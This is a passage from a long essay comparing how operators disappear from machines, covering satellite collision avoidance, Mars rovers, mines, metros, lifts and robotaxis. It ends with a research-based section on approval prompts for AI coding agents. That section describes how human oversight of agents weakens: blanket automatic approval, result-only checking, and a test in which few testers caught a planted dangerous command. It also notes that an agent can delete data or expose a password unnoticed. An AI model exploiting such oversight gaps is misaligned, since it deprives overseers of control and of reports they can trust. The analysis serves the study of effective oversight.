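where R is the combined radius of the objects, σ is the uncertainty and d is the expected miss distance. With a radius of 10 metres, an uncertainty of 200 metres and a miss distance of 500 metres, the probability is about one in 18,000. If better tracking halves the uncertainty and the expected miss stays the same, it drops to one in 54 million. Waiting for more data can therefore make a manoeuvre unnecessary, but it also leaves less time to carry one out.

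ESA usually acts when the probability of a collision exceeds one in 10,000. Analysts design a manoeuvre and check that it won't bring the satellite close to another object. Other staff book time on a ground station and send the commands. Fuel is a small part of the cost. ESA's *Collision avoidance* (2021) describes a 15-second manoeuvre that interrupted a satellite's work for eight hours.

In 2019 ESA had to move its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus away from a satellite in SpaceX's Starlink internet network. ESA analysts watched the collision risk rise for several days and contacted SpaceX on a Wednesday (ESA 2019). SpaceX replied within a day that it had no plans to move its satellite. The risk passed ESA's threshold on Thursday evening and had reached about one in 1,000 when ESA made the final decision on Sunday. Aeolus fired its thrusters on Monday morning, less than an hour before the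 predicted encounter. SpaceX later said that a bug in its paging system had kept its operator from noticing the increased risk, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*.

Collision-avoidance manoeuvres are rare for any one satellite. According to Pultarova's *Artificial intelligence is learning how to dodge space junk in orbit* (2021), ESA's controllers made one about every two weeks across the whole fleet and tracked at least five times as many close encounters. Indian missions made 18 in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Collision alerts for Indian satellites in 2025*.

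### Starlink's automatic version

Starlink's satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, according to SpaceX (2026). They averaged one every 76 seconds, so the fleet made as many in about 23 minutes as India's satellites do in a year. In the previous six months the fleet made 148,696, Bela reports in *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink*.

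Starlink satellites use tracking data much as ESA does, but they assess collision risk and plan manoeuvres without human input. In slides quoted in Tesmanian's *Starlink orbital safety*, SpaceX told its regulator that people remain "in an oversight role".

Starlink also manoeuvres at a collision risk of three in 10 million, a threshold over 300 times stricter than the usual one in 10,000. It would therefore move in the one-in-18,000 example above, while ESA would keep watching. In 2022 Starlink's threshold was one in 100,000, according to Space Explored's *SpaceX reaffirms importance of space sustainability for Starlink and other satellites* (2022), so part of the growth in manoeuvres since then must come from the stricter rule.

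The operator of a large fleet has good reason to be strict about collision risk. If SpaceX ignored 400,000 close passes a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, it should expect a collision every two and a half years. An operator of 20 satellites that ignored the same number per satellite should expect one every 1,250 years.

Hugh Lewis, a space safety researcher, estimates that each manoeuvre still leaves about a one-in-a-million risk of collision, and he expects Starlink to reach a million manoeuvres in total as early as June 2027 (Pultarova, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). If he is right about the risk, the chance of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres is about 63%. Tommaso Sgobba, another expert in the same article, says that predictions are so uncertain that satellites often burn fuel "dodging ghosts".

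### The analysts SpaceX would need

ESA said in 2019 that about two alerts per satellite per week needed "hours" of an analyst's time. The table assumes four hours per review, 1,800 working hours per analyst per year and 10,000 satellites.

| What analysts would review | Reviews a year | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Only events that led to a Starlink manoeuvre | 414,000 | 920 |
| Two alerts per satellite per week, as at ESA | 1.04 million | 2,300 |
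| Five events for every Starlink manoeuvre | 2.07 million | 4,600 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison because the other two depend on how often Starlink satellites manoeuvre, and they can do so often partly because no analyst has to prepare each manoeuvre. By the same method, ESA's 20 satellites need fewer than five analysts, though covering nights and weekends takes about five people anyway.

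If each analyst cost $150,000 a year, ESA would spend about $700,000 a year on analysts and SpaceX $345 million. An automatic system that cost $10 million a year to develop and run would lose money at ESA but save SpaceX many times its cost. ESA has moved slowly. It began its automation project in 2020, and the system was still a prototype on the ground in August 2025, according to ESA's *CREAM* (2025).

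This supports the scale explanation better than most comparisons between industries, because the job is so similar. But Starlink's satellites are nearly identical and SpaceX designed them for automatic avoidance, while ESA's missions differ from one another and carry instruments that a manoeuvre may interrupt. Losing one of 10,000 satellites also matters less to the owner than losing the only one of its kind. *Collision avoidance*, from Germany's aerospace centre DLR, gives the possible loss of a satellite as a reason many operators leave the final decision to an analyst.

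A small fleet can use the technology if someone pays for it. In NASA's Starling experiment, one of four small spacecraft planned and carried out its own manoeuvre to avoid a Starlink satellite. Small fleets have less experience to learn from, though. When ESA tried machine learning, Tim Flohrer, then head of its debris office, said the agency had made too few manoeuvres to provide much training data.

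Starlink's growth provides only limited evidence of how fleet size affects automation, because the company had reason to automate long before its fleet was large. When its pager failed in 2019, it had launched only 60 satellites but was already planning 12,000.

SpaceX could have people approve each manoeuvre after a more superficial check. At three minutes per manoeuvre, three people on duty at a time could just about keep up, but they would have little chance of finding a mistake, since ESA's analysts need hours.

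Human approval can also take too long. In late 2025, another operator's satellite changed course without warning five hours before it was due to pass a Starlink satellite, reducing the expected distance between them from about 9,000 metres to 60. The Starlink satellite reacted within an hour of SpaceX detecting the change. *Stargaze*, SpaceX's description of its tracking system, suggests that the response might have failed if it had required human approval. A team already on duty might have responded in time, but the steps ESA followed for Aeolus took days.

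### What people still decide

SpaceX staff choose the threshold, the orbits and when to retire a satellite. Staff are also on call around the clock to deal with other operators, and this work is much harder to automate because it depends on what those operators do.

If two active satellites both manoeuvre to avoid a collision, they can move into each other's way, so one operator needs to know what the other plans. Operators usually coordinate by phone or email, and NASA says that manoeuvres can therefore take several days to plan and carry out. ESA (2026) finds that more close approaches in lower orbits now require coordination between active operators.

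SpaceX, Amazon Leo, Eutelsat and Iridium have signed AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), under which a satellite travelling through others' orbits is normally the one that moves to avoid a collision. SpaceX often arranges for the passing satellite to move early, while Starlink keeps the right to move later if the risk remains, so the two sides do not have to contact each other about every manoeuvre.

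These arrangements fail when operators don't share good information. SpaceX complains that many don't publish their satellites' planned paths, and that Chinese and Russian operators often provide no contact details either. Some published paths are physically impossible. In 22 cases during the half-year, Starlink satellites failed to reduce the risk as intended. SpaceX attributes 19 to late or poor predictions of the other object's path and three to an outage of the American website that distributes warnings. In August 2026, SpaceX opened its tracking service to other operators for free, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026).

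### Too far away to steer

Deep-space probes have to act alone at times because radio signals take so long to reach them. A signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to get to Mars, depending on where the planets are, and about a day to reach Voyager 1, the most distant probe. Even if a controller responds as soon as they see a problem, the command arrives twice that long after the problem began. Scale doesn't explain this autonomy. Most missions have only one probe, so if scale were the only cause, deep-space probes would be among the last craft to act alone.

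Probes therefore carry fault protection, software that monitors temperatures, power, computers and which way the craft is pointing. It can switch to a backup part or put the craft into safe mode. In safe mode, the probe shuts down everything it doesn't need, keeps itself powered and in contact with Earth, and waits for instructions.

In July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe flew past Pluto, its main computer became overloaded. The probe switched to its backup computer and contacted Earth. Signals took about nine hours to travel there and back, and engineers needed three days to get the probe ready for the flyby again. The software had to keep the probe safe for only the first few hours, and people solved the problem.

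A probe can't stop and wait for instructions during a landing. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, the descent took about seven minutes, while its signals took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth. By the time controllers learned that the rover had entered the atmosphere, it was already on the ground. On the way down, it compared camera images with a stored map to find its position, then steered towards a safe spot. People had chosen the landing area and prepared the map long before.

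The signal delay to the Moon is much shorter, about 1.3 seconds each way. In the 1970s, Soviet crews of five on Earth drove two Lunokhod rovers there using pictures from the rovers' cameras. The second covered about 39 km in around four months, a distance that took NASA's Opportunity rover more than ten years on Mars. Each lunar rover was a single craft too, so scale can't explain why people steered it directly. But the Soviet engineers had no real alternative, because computers of the time couldn't have driven a rover.

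### The Remote Agent experiment

Fault protection reacts to problems, but people normally plan a probe's work and send it a list of timed commands. In May 1999, NASA tested Remote Agent, software that did this planning on board the probe Deep Space 1. Engineers gave the software goals, such as taking pictures for navigation and running the engine at certain times.

Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive program carried it out, and a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out what had failed. Engineers simulated several faults, including a camera that wouldn't switch off and a stuck thruster valve, and the software dealt with them.

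On the second day, a timing error left parts of the program waiting for each other, and the engine kept running when it should have stopped. Engineers on the ground noticed, halted the test and found the cause. A second run later that week completed the remaining goals.

The experiment showed that a probe could plan for itself, but most missions have kept their planners on Earth. A mission with one craft would save the cost of only one planning team, and it would have to pay to develop and test the software that replaced them.

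### Rovers that drive themselves

A Mars rover that navigates for itself takes pairs of pictures, builds a three-dimensional map from them, looks for rocks and steep slopes, and chooses a safe path towards its destination. Then it drives a short way and repeats the process. Perseverance has an extra computer for processing images, so it can do this while moving, whereas earlier rovers had to keep stopping to process theirs.

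Perseverance drove 17.7 km in its first Martian year, and its navigation software assessed the ground for 88% of that distance. Opportunity drove 45 km in its lifetime, and its software assessed the ground for about 2.4 km, or 5%. The signal delay was the same for both rovers, so it can't account for the change. Delay made self-driving useful, but the technology had to improve before a rover could do most of its driving that way.

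The 88% refers only to how the rover drove. People choose where it goes and mark areas to avoid. In a normal planning cycle, scientists study the latest pictures and choose targets, then engineers write the commands, test them and send them to Mars. The rover may drive for hundreds of metres without anyone reviewing the path, while following a plan that people approved.

NASA budgeted roughly $300 million to operate Perseverance for its first Martian year (687 days), or about $160 million per Earth year. The rover cost around $2.4 billion to build and launch, and with that much invested in one machine, a large planning team is worth paying for. Giving 10,000 rovers the same attention would cost about $1.6 trillion a year.

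AI models have begun to do some of the planning. In December 2025, Perseverance made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along routes that Anthropic's model Claude had planned. Claude used orbital images and slope data to choose a series of points for the rover to follow, a job human planners normally do.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover, reviewed both plans before sending them. They tested the commands on a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables. They made small changes, partly because ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't seen showed some sand ripples more clearly. The engineers estimated that using Claude this way could halve the time needed to plan a route. This would save planners work, and people would still approve the plans. The review didn't delay the rover, because it has to wait for its next instructions anyway.

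### Which checks disappear

Because of signal delay, nobody on Earth can stop Perseverance just before it hits a rock, however many people NASA employs, so the rover has to recognise the rock on its own. But the delay doesn't prevent people from approving the day's plan beforehand or studying the results afterwards, and with a single rover they have enough staff to do both.

Starlink has too many satellites for people to approve each manoeuvre. Signals reach the satellites in a fraction of a second, so distance wouldn't stop an analyst from approving or cancelling one, but hiring enough analysts to examine every manoeuvre properly would be very expensive, and some warnings come too late for a slow review. People instead set the rules in advance, handle exceptions and investigate failures. With a fleet of thousands of rovers on Mars, people would probably lose both live control, because of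 distance, and approval of each day's plan, because of scale.

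## The five industries compared

Comparisons within one industry can hold the task or the scale roughly constant, but they can't explain why Rio Tinto's ore trains run without drivers while airliners still have pilots. The table compares the main cases across industries. The operators' share is the part of total yearly cost, including equipment, that operators would account for if every unit had its own. Figures marked "est." are estimates. The ratings for normal running and for proving safety are judgements based on how well machines do the job, not on when owners automated it.

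| Case | Units | Operators' share of cost | Normal running | Proving safety | Harm from one failure | New build or retrofit | First full autonomy | Present share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haul trucks | Tens to hundreds per mine | est. 5–20% | Easier | Moderate | People on site | Both | 2008 | Over 10% in Australia, including autonomous-ready |
| Amazon, moving shelves | Most of over 1 million robots | est. over 50% | Easier | Low | Damaged goods | New | By 2012 | est. nearly all, where it has drive units |
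| Amazon, picking items | est. tens of thousands of jobs | est. over 50% | Harder | Low | Dropped goods | Both | None | est. under 1% |
| New metro lines | est. dozens of trains each | est. 5–15% | Easier | Moderate | Hundreds of passengers | New | 1981 | 73% in 2025 |
| Existing metro lines | est. dozens of trains each | est. 5–15% | Easier | Moderate | Hundreds of passengers | Retrofit | By 2012 | est. under 5% |
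| Rio Tinto's ore trains | About 60 | est. 5% | Easier | Moderate | Few outsiders | Retrofit | 2018 | Whole network |
| Airliners | Nearly 30,000 | est. 6–10% | Easier | Very high | Hundreds of deaths | Both | None | 0% |
| Delivery drones | est. thousands | est. over 50% | Easier | Moderate | Usually slight | New | By 2025 | est. most deliveries |
| Starlink, avoiding collisions | About 10,000 | est. under 10% | Easier | Low | A replaceable satellite, debris | New | est. by 2022 | est. nearly all |
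| ESA, avoiding collisions | About 20 | est. under 1% | Easier | Moderate | A unique satellite, debris | Retrofit | None | 0% |
| Deep-space probes | Usually one | est. up to 40% | Harder | Moderate | The whole mission | New | est. 1970s | Emergencies and landings only |

The estimates of operators' share of costs are rough. The haul truck estimate is based on a large truck costing $2.7 million a year before drivers' pay, and each driver earning between $30,000 and $150,000. The probe estimate spreads Perseverance's building and launch costs over ten years and counts the whole operations budget as staff costs.

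### How well each explanation does

Haul trucks and probes are hard to score because they are only partly autonomous. The other nine rows have a fairly clear outcome. Operators have mostly gone from five of them (moving shelves, new metro lines, ore trains, drones and Starlink) and remain in the other four. Simple rules can predict which of the nine still have operators.

| Rule for predicting full autonomy | Right out of nine | Wrong about |
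|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 units | 5 | Picking, new metro lines, ore trains, airliners |
| Operators are over 20% of cost | 5 | Picking, new metro lines, ore trains, Starlink |
| Normal running is easier | 6 | Existing metro lines, airliners, ESA |
| Owners can build it new | 6 | Picking, ore trains, airliners |
| Running is easier and proving safety is not very hard | 7 | Existing metro lines, ESA |

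Scale alone is a poor predictor of where full autonomy arrives first. Amazon has a huge amount of picking to do, and people still do it. Deep-space probes, which the scoring leaves out, are also evidence against scale, since even a single craft has to act alone when its signals take hours to reach Earth.

Technical difficulty alone predicts slightly better than deployment scale, but it can't explain why most metro trains still have drivers when computers have been able to drive them since the 1960s. Counting the burden of proof as part of difficulty corrects the prediction for airliners. In the two industries where the prediction is still wrong, the machine could do the job but converting would cost the owner too much. Full autonomy therefore seems to depend first on difficulty and then on the owner's cost of converting.

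Nine cases are too few to test this properly. Guessing by coin toss would get at least seven right 9% of the time, and someone who tried six such random rules would have a 43% chance of finding at least one that did so well. A good rule is also easy to write after seeing the answers. The cases are all well documented, so they exclude many projects that failed before anyone wrote much about them.

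The causes also tend to occur together. Analysts would cost Starlink and ESA about the same, roughly $35,000 per satellite a year, so the saving per satellite can't explain why only Starlink replaced analysts. But the two fleets also differ in size, age and the value of each satellite, and any of these differences might explain it.

### The wage in each tonne or trip

The operators' share of cost predicts the outcomes in this test no better than the number of units does. It correctly predicts that airliners keep their pilots, but wrongly predicts that Starlink would keep its analysts. Within an industry, though, the operator's cost per unit of output explains some things that the number of units can't.

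Rio Tinto started using driverless trucks in 2008 but didn't remove the drivers from its trains until 2018, in the same region and at similar wages. If each driver costs $200,000 a year, drivers' pay comes to about 50 cents per tonne of rock moved a few kilometres by trucks like those in Parreira's nine-truck example. For an ore train, it comes to about 18 cents per tonne moved roughly 400 km. The company therefore had much more to gain per tonne-kilometre from automating the trucks. The train project also ran years late, so wages explain only part of the gap.

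The same measure explains why delivery drones were better candidates for full autonomy than airliners. But high labour costs don't make a robot capable of picking a soft toy from a crowded shelf.

### Rival explanations

Many accounts of driverless mines, including Robotics and Automation News' *Heavy-duty autonomy in controlled, off-road environments delivers efficiency and safety gains*, emphasise the controlled environment. This explanation also fits warehouses and ore railways. But control matters mainly because it makes the task easier, so old metros are as much a problem for this explanation as for the difficulty explanation. It also doesn't explain why most diggers still have operators when they work in the same controlled pits as driverless trucks.

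A single owner who bears the liability can decide faster, which Pethe considers an advantage of mines. But some tractors already till fields without drivers, even though he describes farm liability as shared among the manufacturer, the software supplier and the farmer. Having one responsible owner is also not enough, since most metro authorities are in that position and keep their drivers.

Unions can delay automation, depending on whom they represent. In *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, Parker (2022) compares two kinds of union. A typographers' union at New York's newspapers fought a long and costly campaign against automation, while industrial unions that covered many occupations cautiously accepted it. A union whose members all do the threatened job has more to lose, which may help explain resistance from train drivers and pilots. But Chinese cities, which have no independent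 unions, have also mostly kept drivers on their old metro lines, and the main American pilots' union opposed two-person cockpits without managing to prevent them.

Law is a stronger alternative explanation in aviation, but regulators require two pilots largely because nobody has proved another arrangement safe. Mines have more freedom because company safety standards, rather than traffic law, govern vehicles on private land, so managers can approve a system themselves, according to Robotics and Automation News. China's government even promoted driverless trucks.

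Danger to the operator gives owners another reason to automate. According to Robotics and Automation News, mines often justify driverless trucks on safety grounds before they consider productivity. But danger alone doesn't explain the order in which machines lost their operators. Underground machines, whose operators face more danger, generally didn't lose them before open-pit trucks did. Driving a metro is fairly safe, yet metros started to go driverless decades before mine trucks.

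Harm to outsiders has the opposite effect, because it makes regulators and the public less tolerant of failure. This fits the continued use of pilots on airliners and the limits on drones over populated areas. It also means that one accident can stop a whole fleet. The Wire China's *A Slow but Steady Acceleration* reports that Chinese authorities suspended Hello's robotaxi service in Zhuzhou after a serious accident there involving one of the company's vehicles. It compares this with a 2023 accident in San Francisco that eventually led General Motors to close its robotaxi company, Cruise. But harm to outsiders is not the deciding factor, since robotaxis already operate on city streets while pilots still fly cargo jets over the oceans.

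### Fleets that grew because the operators left

A more basic problem with the unit counts in the table is that automation may have caused some of them. Once a machine no longer needs an operator, owners can afford smaller machines and more of them, as with the 40-ton trucks in Pronto's simulation, Lille's short trains and delivery drones.

Amazon's drive units are an extreme case. Before the company had them, people walked to the shelves, and there were no shelf-moving machines. The million robots therefore can't be why Amazon automated the walking, although the amount of walking might be.

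The airliners, old metro lines and ore trains all existed before anyone tried to remove their operators, so automation can't have inflated their numbers. Among these cases, the number of units is a poor predictor of full autonomy, because about 60 ore trains lost their drivers while nearly 30,000 airliners kept their pilots. The best evidence that scale matters comes from comparing users with the same task, such as large mines and small quarries, or Starlink and ESA.

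Scale can also be both a cause and a result of automation. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* studies AT&T, the American telephone company, where operators once made up over half the workforce. Inventors developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took most of a century to finish. Operators were involved in nearly every part of the business, so the company had to reorganise before it could replace them. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. It then helped AT&T grow, which made further automation worthwhile.

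Robotaxis may be starting to show a similar effect. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. An empty robotaxi uses electricity and wears out its tyres, but the company pays no driver, so it can afford to send the car further or keep it waiting. Weak demand could also produce empty miles. In either case, cars or miles can grow faster than trips, so trips are the better measure of scale.

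Tonnes moved before conversion are a safer measure than trucks, and researchers could similarly count passengers, parcels or telephone calls in other industries. Even this approach doesn't work for satellites, because Starlink's internet service didn't exist before the fleet.

### Lifts

Lifts are a useful check because their operators almost completely disappeared. The economist James Bessen found that lift operator was the only one of 270 occupations in the 1950 American census to have since disappeared because of automation (World Economic Forum, *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated in the last 60*, 2017).

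Operators of early lifts controlled the speed, stopped the car level with the floor and worked the doors. According to *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, by the architectural historian Lee Gray in Elevator World, lifts without operators began in private houses in the 1890s and spread to small apartment buildings. Passengers pressed buttons and worked the doors themselves. These lifts were slow and answered only one call at a time.

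In 1925, engineers at the lift manufacturer Otis filed a patent for an operatorless system that could collect several passengers in one trip and share calls between lifts. The system still wasn't common in busy buildings. Gray describes other lifts that had an operator at rush hour and ran automatically the rest of the day. Otis also sold a version for buildings that wanted to keep operators. Its doors opened automatically and the operator closed them, while passengers in the operatorless version still worked the doors by hand. Gray suggests that power doors may have seemed unsafe without an operator.

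The engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted by The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, evidently leaving out early lifts in houses. Miller (2026), in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, finds 25 years between the first lift that could run without an operator and the first office tower to use lifts that way.

Fear is the popular explanation for the gap. A radio report from WLRN (2015) says automatic lifts took more than 50 years to become widespread because the public was uncomfortable with them, and that a recorded voice and a large red stop button helped. In some versions of the story, a 1945 operators' strike then forced owners to act. Miller once told that story but now disputes it, and argues that several ordinary forces had to combine.

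Evidence from New York also counts against fear as the main cause. The number of lift operators there fell 71%, from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to their union's president in a news report reproduced by Realtime1960s. Owners cut these jobs while some riders were still afraid. The same report describes women who refused to enter an empty automatic lift and waited for other passengers. Riders' objections did matter in a few places. New York's subway automated the lifts at several deep stations in the 1970s but kept attendants in them for decades, partly because passengers and a union protested.

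Technical difficulty explains the delay better than deployment scale does. A lift whose doors passengers had to work themselves was good enough for a quiet apartment house but not for an office lobby at nine in the morning. If automatic doors were the missing part, the delay for office towers was about two years instead of 25. Few American towers went up between the early 1930s and the end of the Second World War, so owners also had few chances to install new systems without a retrofit.

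The number of lifts would have predicted the wrong order, since a private house has one and a tower may have dozens. The operator's cost per trip would have been a better predictor. Gray reports that in the 1920s, two apartment-house lifts running around the clock needed four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year. If those lifts carried 400 passengers a day, the operators cost 2.7 cents per passenger. With ten times as many passengers and the same staff, they would have cost about a quarter of a cent per passenger. Lifts in quiet buildings were both easier to automate and more expensive to staff per trip, so we can't tell from lifts whether difficulty or cost mattered more.

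### Robotaxis

The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) counted 8,000 robotaxis worldwide in 2025. Three companies together now have more than that. DiMauro reports 4,000 cars for Waymo. The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 at the end of September 2026, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and its rival WeRide had over 1,800 in July.

Supervision ratios vary widely, partly because people count them differently. Waymo had about 43 cars for each remote agent on duty in February 2026. *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* (Wong) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote worker, rising to 26 by 2035. If Goldman counts everyone employed and not just those on duty, much of the gap disappears. At four and a half employees per post, Waymo's 70 posts would need about 315 people, or one for every 9.5 cars.

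Remote staff also do different work at different companies. Pony.ai's advise the car, calm frightened passengers and remind people to fasten seat belts. Smith's *Comparing Robotaxis* describes how Baidu's remote staff, in early 2025, could steer and brake a car with controls like those in a vehicle. While they do this, the car has an operator again. Human Progress (2026) reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs, and have since relaxed the rule.

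Drivers account for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi service, according to the IEA, so removing them could save a lot. Across Waymo's 400,000 rides a week, remote agents' time averages less than two minutes per ride, which costs about 70 cents at $25 an hour. At the same rate, a taxi driver who spent half an hour on each ride, including waiting, would cost $12.50.

Even so, the IEA finds that robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in both the United States and China. The companies have to pay for sensors, computers, maintenance and control centres. But their cars are getting cheaper. Waymo has cut the cost from over $100,000 for its first commercial model to around $70,000, and Baidu says it can make a car for under $30,000. In *Here at Last the Evolution of the Robotaxi* (2026), the consultancy BCG expects costs to fall to as little as 80 cents per kilometre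 in the United States and 40 cents in China, which would undercut traditional taxis.

The number of robotaxis a company needs to break even depends on which costs are counted. China Services Info's *Major autonomous driving players surpass 1,000-unit robotaxi fleet* reports that WeRide expected to make a profit in Abu Dhabi with around 200 cars. 潮涌AI's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) explains that Pony.ai's cars already earn more than they cost to run in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but this doesn't cover head-office research or expansion into new cities. Pony.ai's operating loss was $68.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $275 million a year at that rate. If each extra car contributed $10,000 a year, the company would need about 27,500 more to cover the loss, though some of its spending is on driverless trucks.

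Taxis partly fit the table's pattern. Companies have a strong reason to automate them because there are many taxis and their drivers are expensive, but crowded streets make the task hard. This suggests that companies would invest heavily and that driverless taxis would arrive late. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 12 years after the first commercial driverless haul trucks started work.

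Robotaxis came before pilotless airliners, even though airliners have an easier environment for most of a flight. A likely reason is that companies can demonstrate a robotaxi's safety sooner. American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. Waymo's cars, at four million miles a week, would cover that distance in 60 weeks, while all the world's airliners would need 50 years to test their much stricter target. Differences between roads and changes to the software make the real test harder. Insurers already seem fairly confident, since Pony AI reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025.

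## Where people have already stopped approving what AI agents do

A Waymo car contacts a person when it needs advice, whereas many AI agents wait for permission even for routine steps. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one job.

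An approval prompt pauses an AI agent until a person answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. This is approval in advance, and a person who answers every prompt is in effect the agent's operator. Most of the evidence on how people respond to these prompts comes from coding.

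### How approval disappears

The simplest way to stop approving an agent's actions is to give it blanket permission by turning off the approval prompts, either entirely or for a whole class of commands.

Other users let the agent finish and check only the result. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 52.3% of survey respondents said they worked this way. But as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an agent can delete data or expose a password along the way without leaving any trace in the finished code.

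A company with many similar cases can check a random sample. If 20 of 1,000 cases are wrong and someone checks 50, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake. But on average they will find only one of the 20, so sampling is better for detecting problems in a system than for protecting a particular customer.

Finally, a second program, rather than a person, can judge each action. It lets most actions through, blocks a few, and may refer the doubtful ones to the user.

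### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models. Claude classified the records because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading them.

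| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval, newer users (under 50 sessions) | About 20% |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, users with 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts, new users | 5% |
| Turns that the user interrupts, experienced users | About 9% |
| Tool calls in software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| Tool calls with a person involved in some way | 73% |
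| Irreversible actions | 0.8% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The first four rows come from Claude Code and the rest from the tool calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent of those calls. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement.

Several things could explain why automatic approval rises with experience, and the records don't show which of them do. Someone who uses an agent all day sees more prompts, so turning them off saves more time. This is the scale explanation applied to one person. Users may also learn which jobs the agent does well. And people who reach 750 sessions are probably more enthusiastic than those who gave up after ten.

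Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher rate of interruption as a sign that they still pay attention. That may be right, but they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

In the tool-call data, a person took part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If ease alone decided where approval disappears, the simple tasks would have the lower figure. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. At ten seconds per approval prompt, a job with five prompts takes less than a minute of someone's time, and a job with 500 takes almost an hour and a half. Another possible explanation is that complex tasks come from more experienced users.

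Better models don't fully explain the trend either. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly even as new models came out, and Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

The low share of irreversible actions, 0.8%, suggests that low stakes matter too. Still, at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take eight irreversible ones on average. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

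### The prompts that people still answer

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March figure. By August they approved 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users approved 97% of Claude's commands but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work. Approving that many commands would be sensible if 97% were harmless. A plan may lead to 50 commands, so a minute spent reading it works out to about a second per command. People seem to keep approval where one decision governs a lot of work. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions is consistent with this. People made most of the planning decisions, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out.

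Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. Testing got high autonomy most often (53%) and planning least often (34%). But differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in the answers, while differences between developers explained 27.6% and about 70% remained unexplained. This fits poorly with the difficulty explanation, though all 11 activities belong to software development, so they may not differ much in difficulty.

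The same survey gives some support to volume as an explanation, since 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Time pressure has a similar effect. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that when a delivery is due in three hours, "I'm not going to read anything."

Evidence is mixed on whether people review agents' actions more carefully when the stakes are higher. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. But Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in their survey. Both results can be true, because a developer may take more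 care over a dangerous command than a harmless one and still take less care than a colleague whose software is less critical. Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

### Formal and effective oversight

Oversight is formal when a person has the authority to stop an action, and effective only if that person would notice a bad action and stop it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them properly, can make formal oversight ineffective.

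Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in approval prompts, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding job. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that volume makes each approval less reliable as well as more burdensome.

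The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't destroy anything of their own, so real developers may catch dangerous commands more often. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts with its own automated check. Even so, developers would have to be several times as careful as the testers to catch most dangerous commands.

Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, too small a difference to mean much. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users hear about more problems and see more approval prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers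 adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

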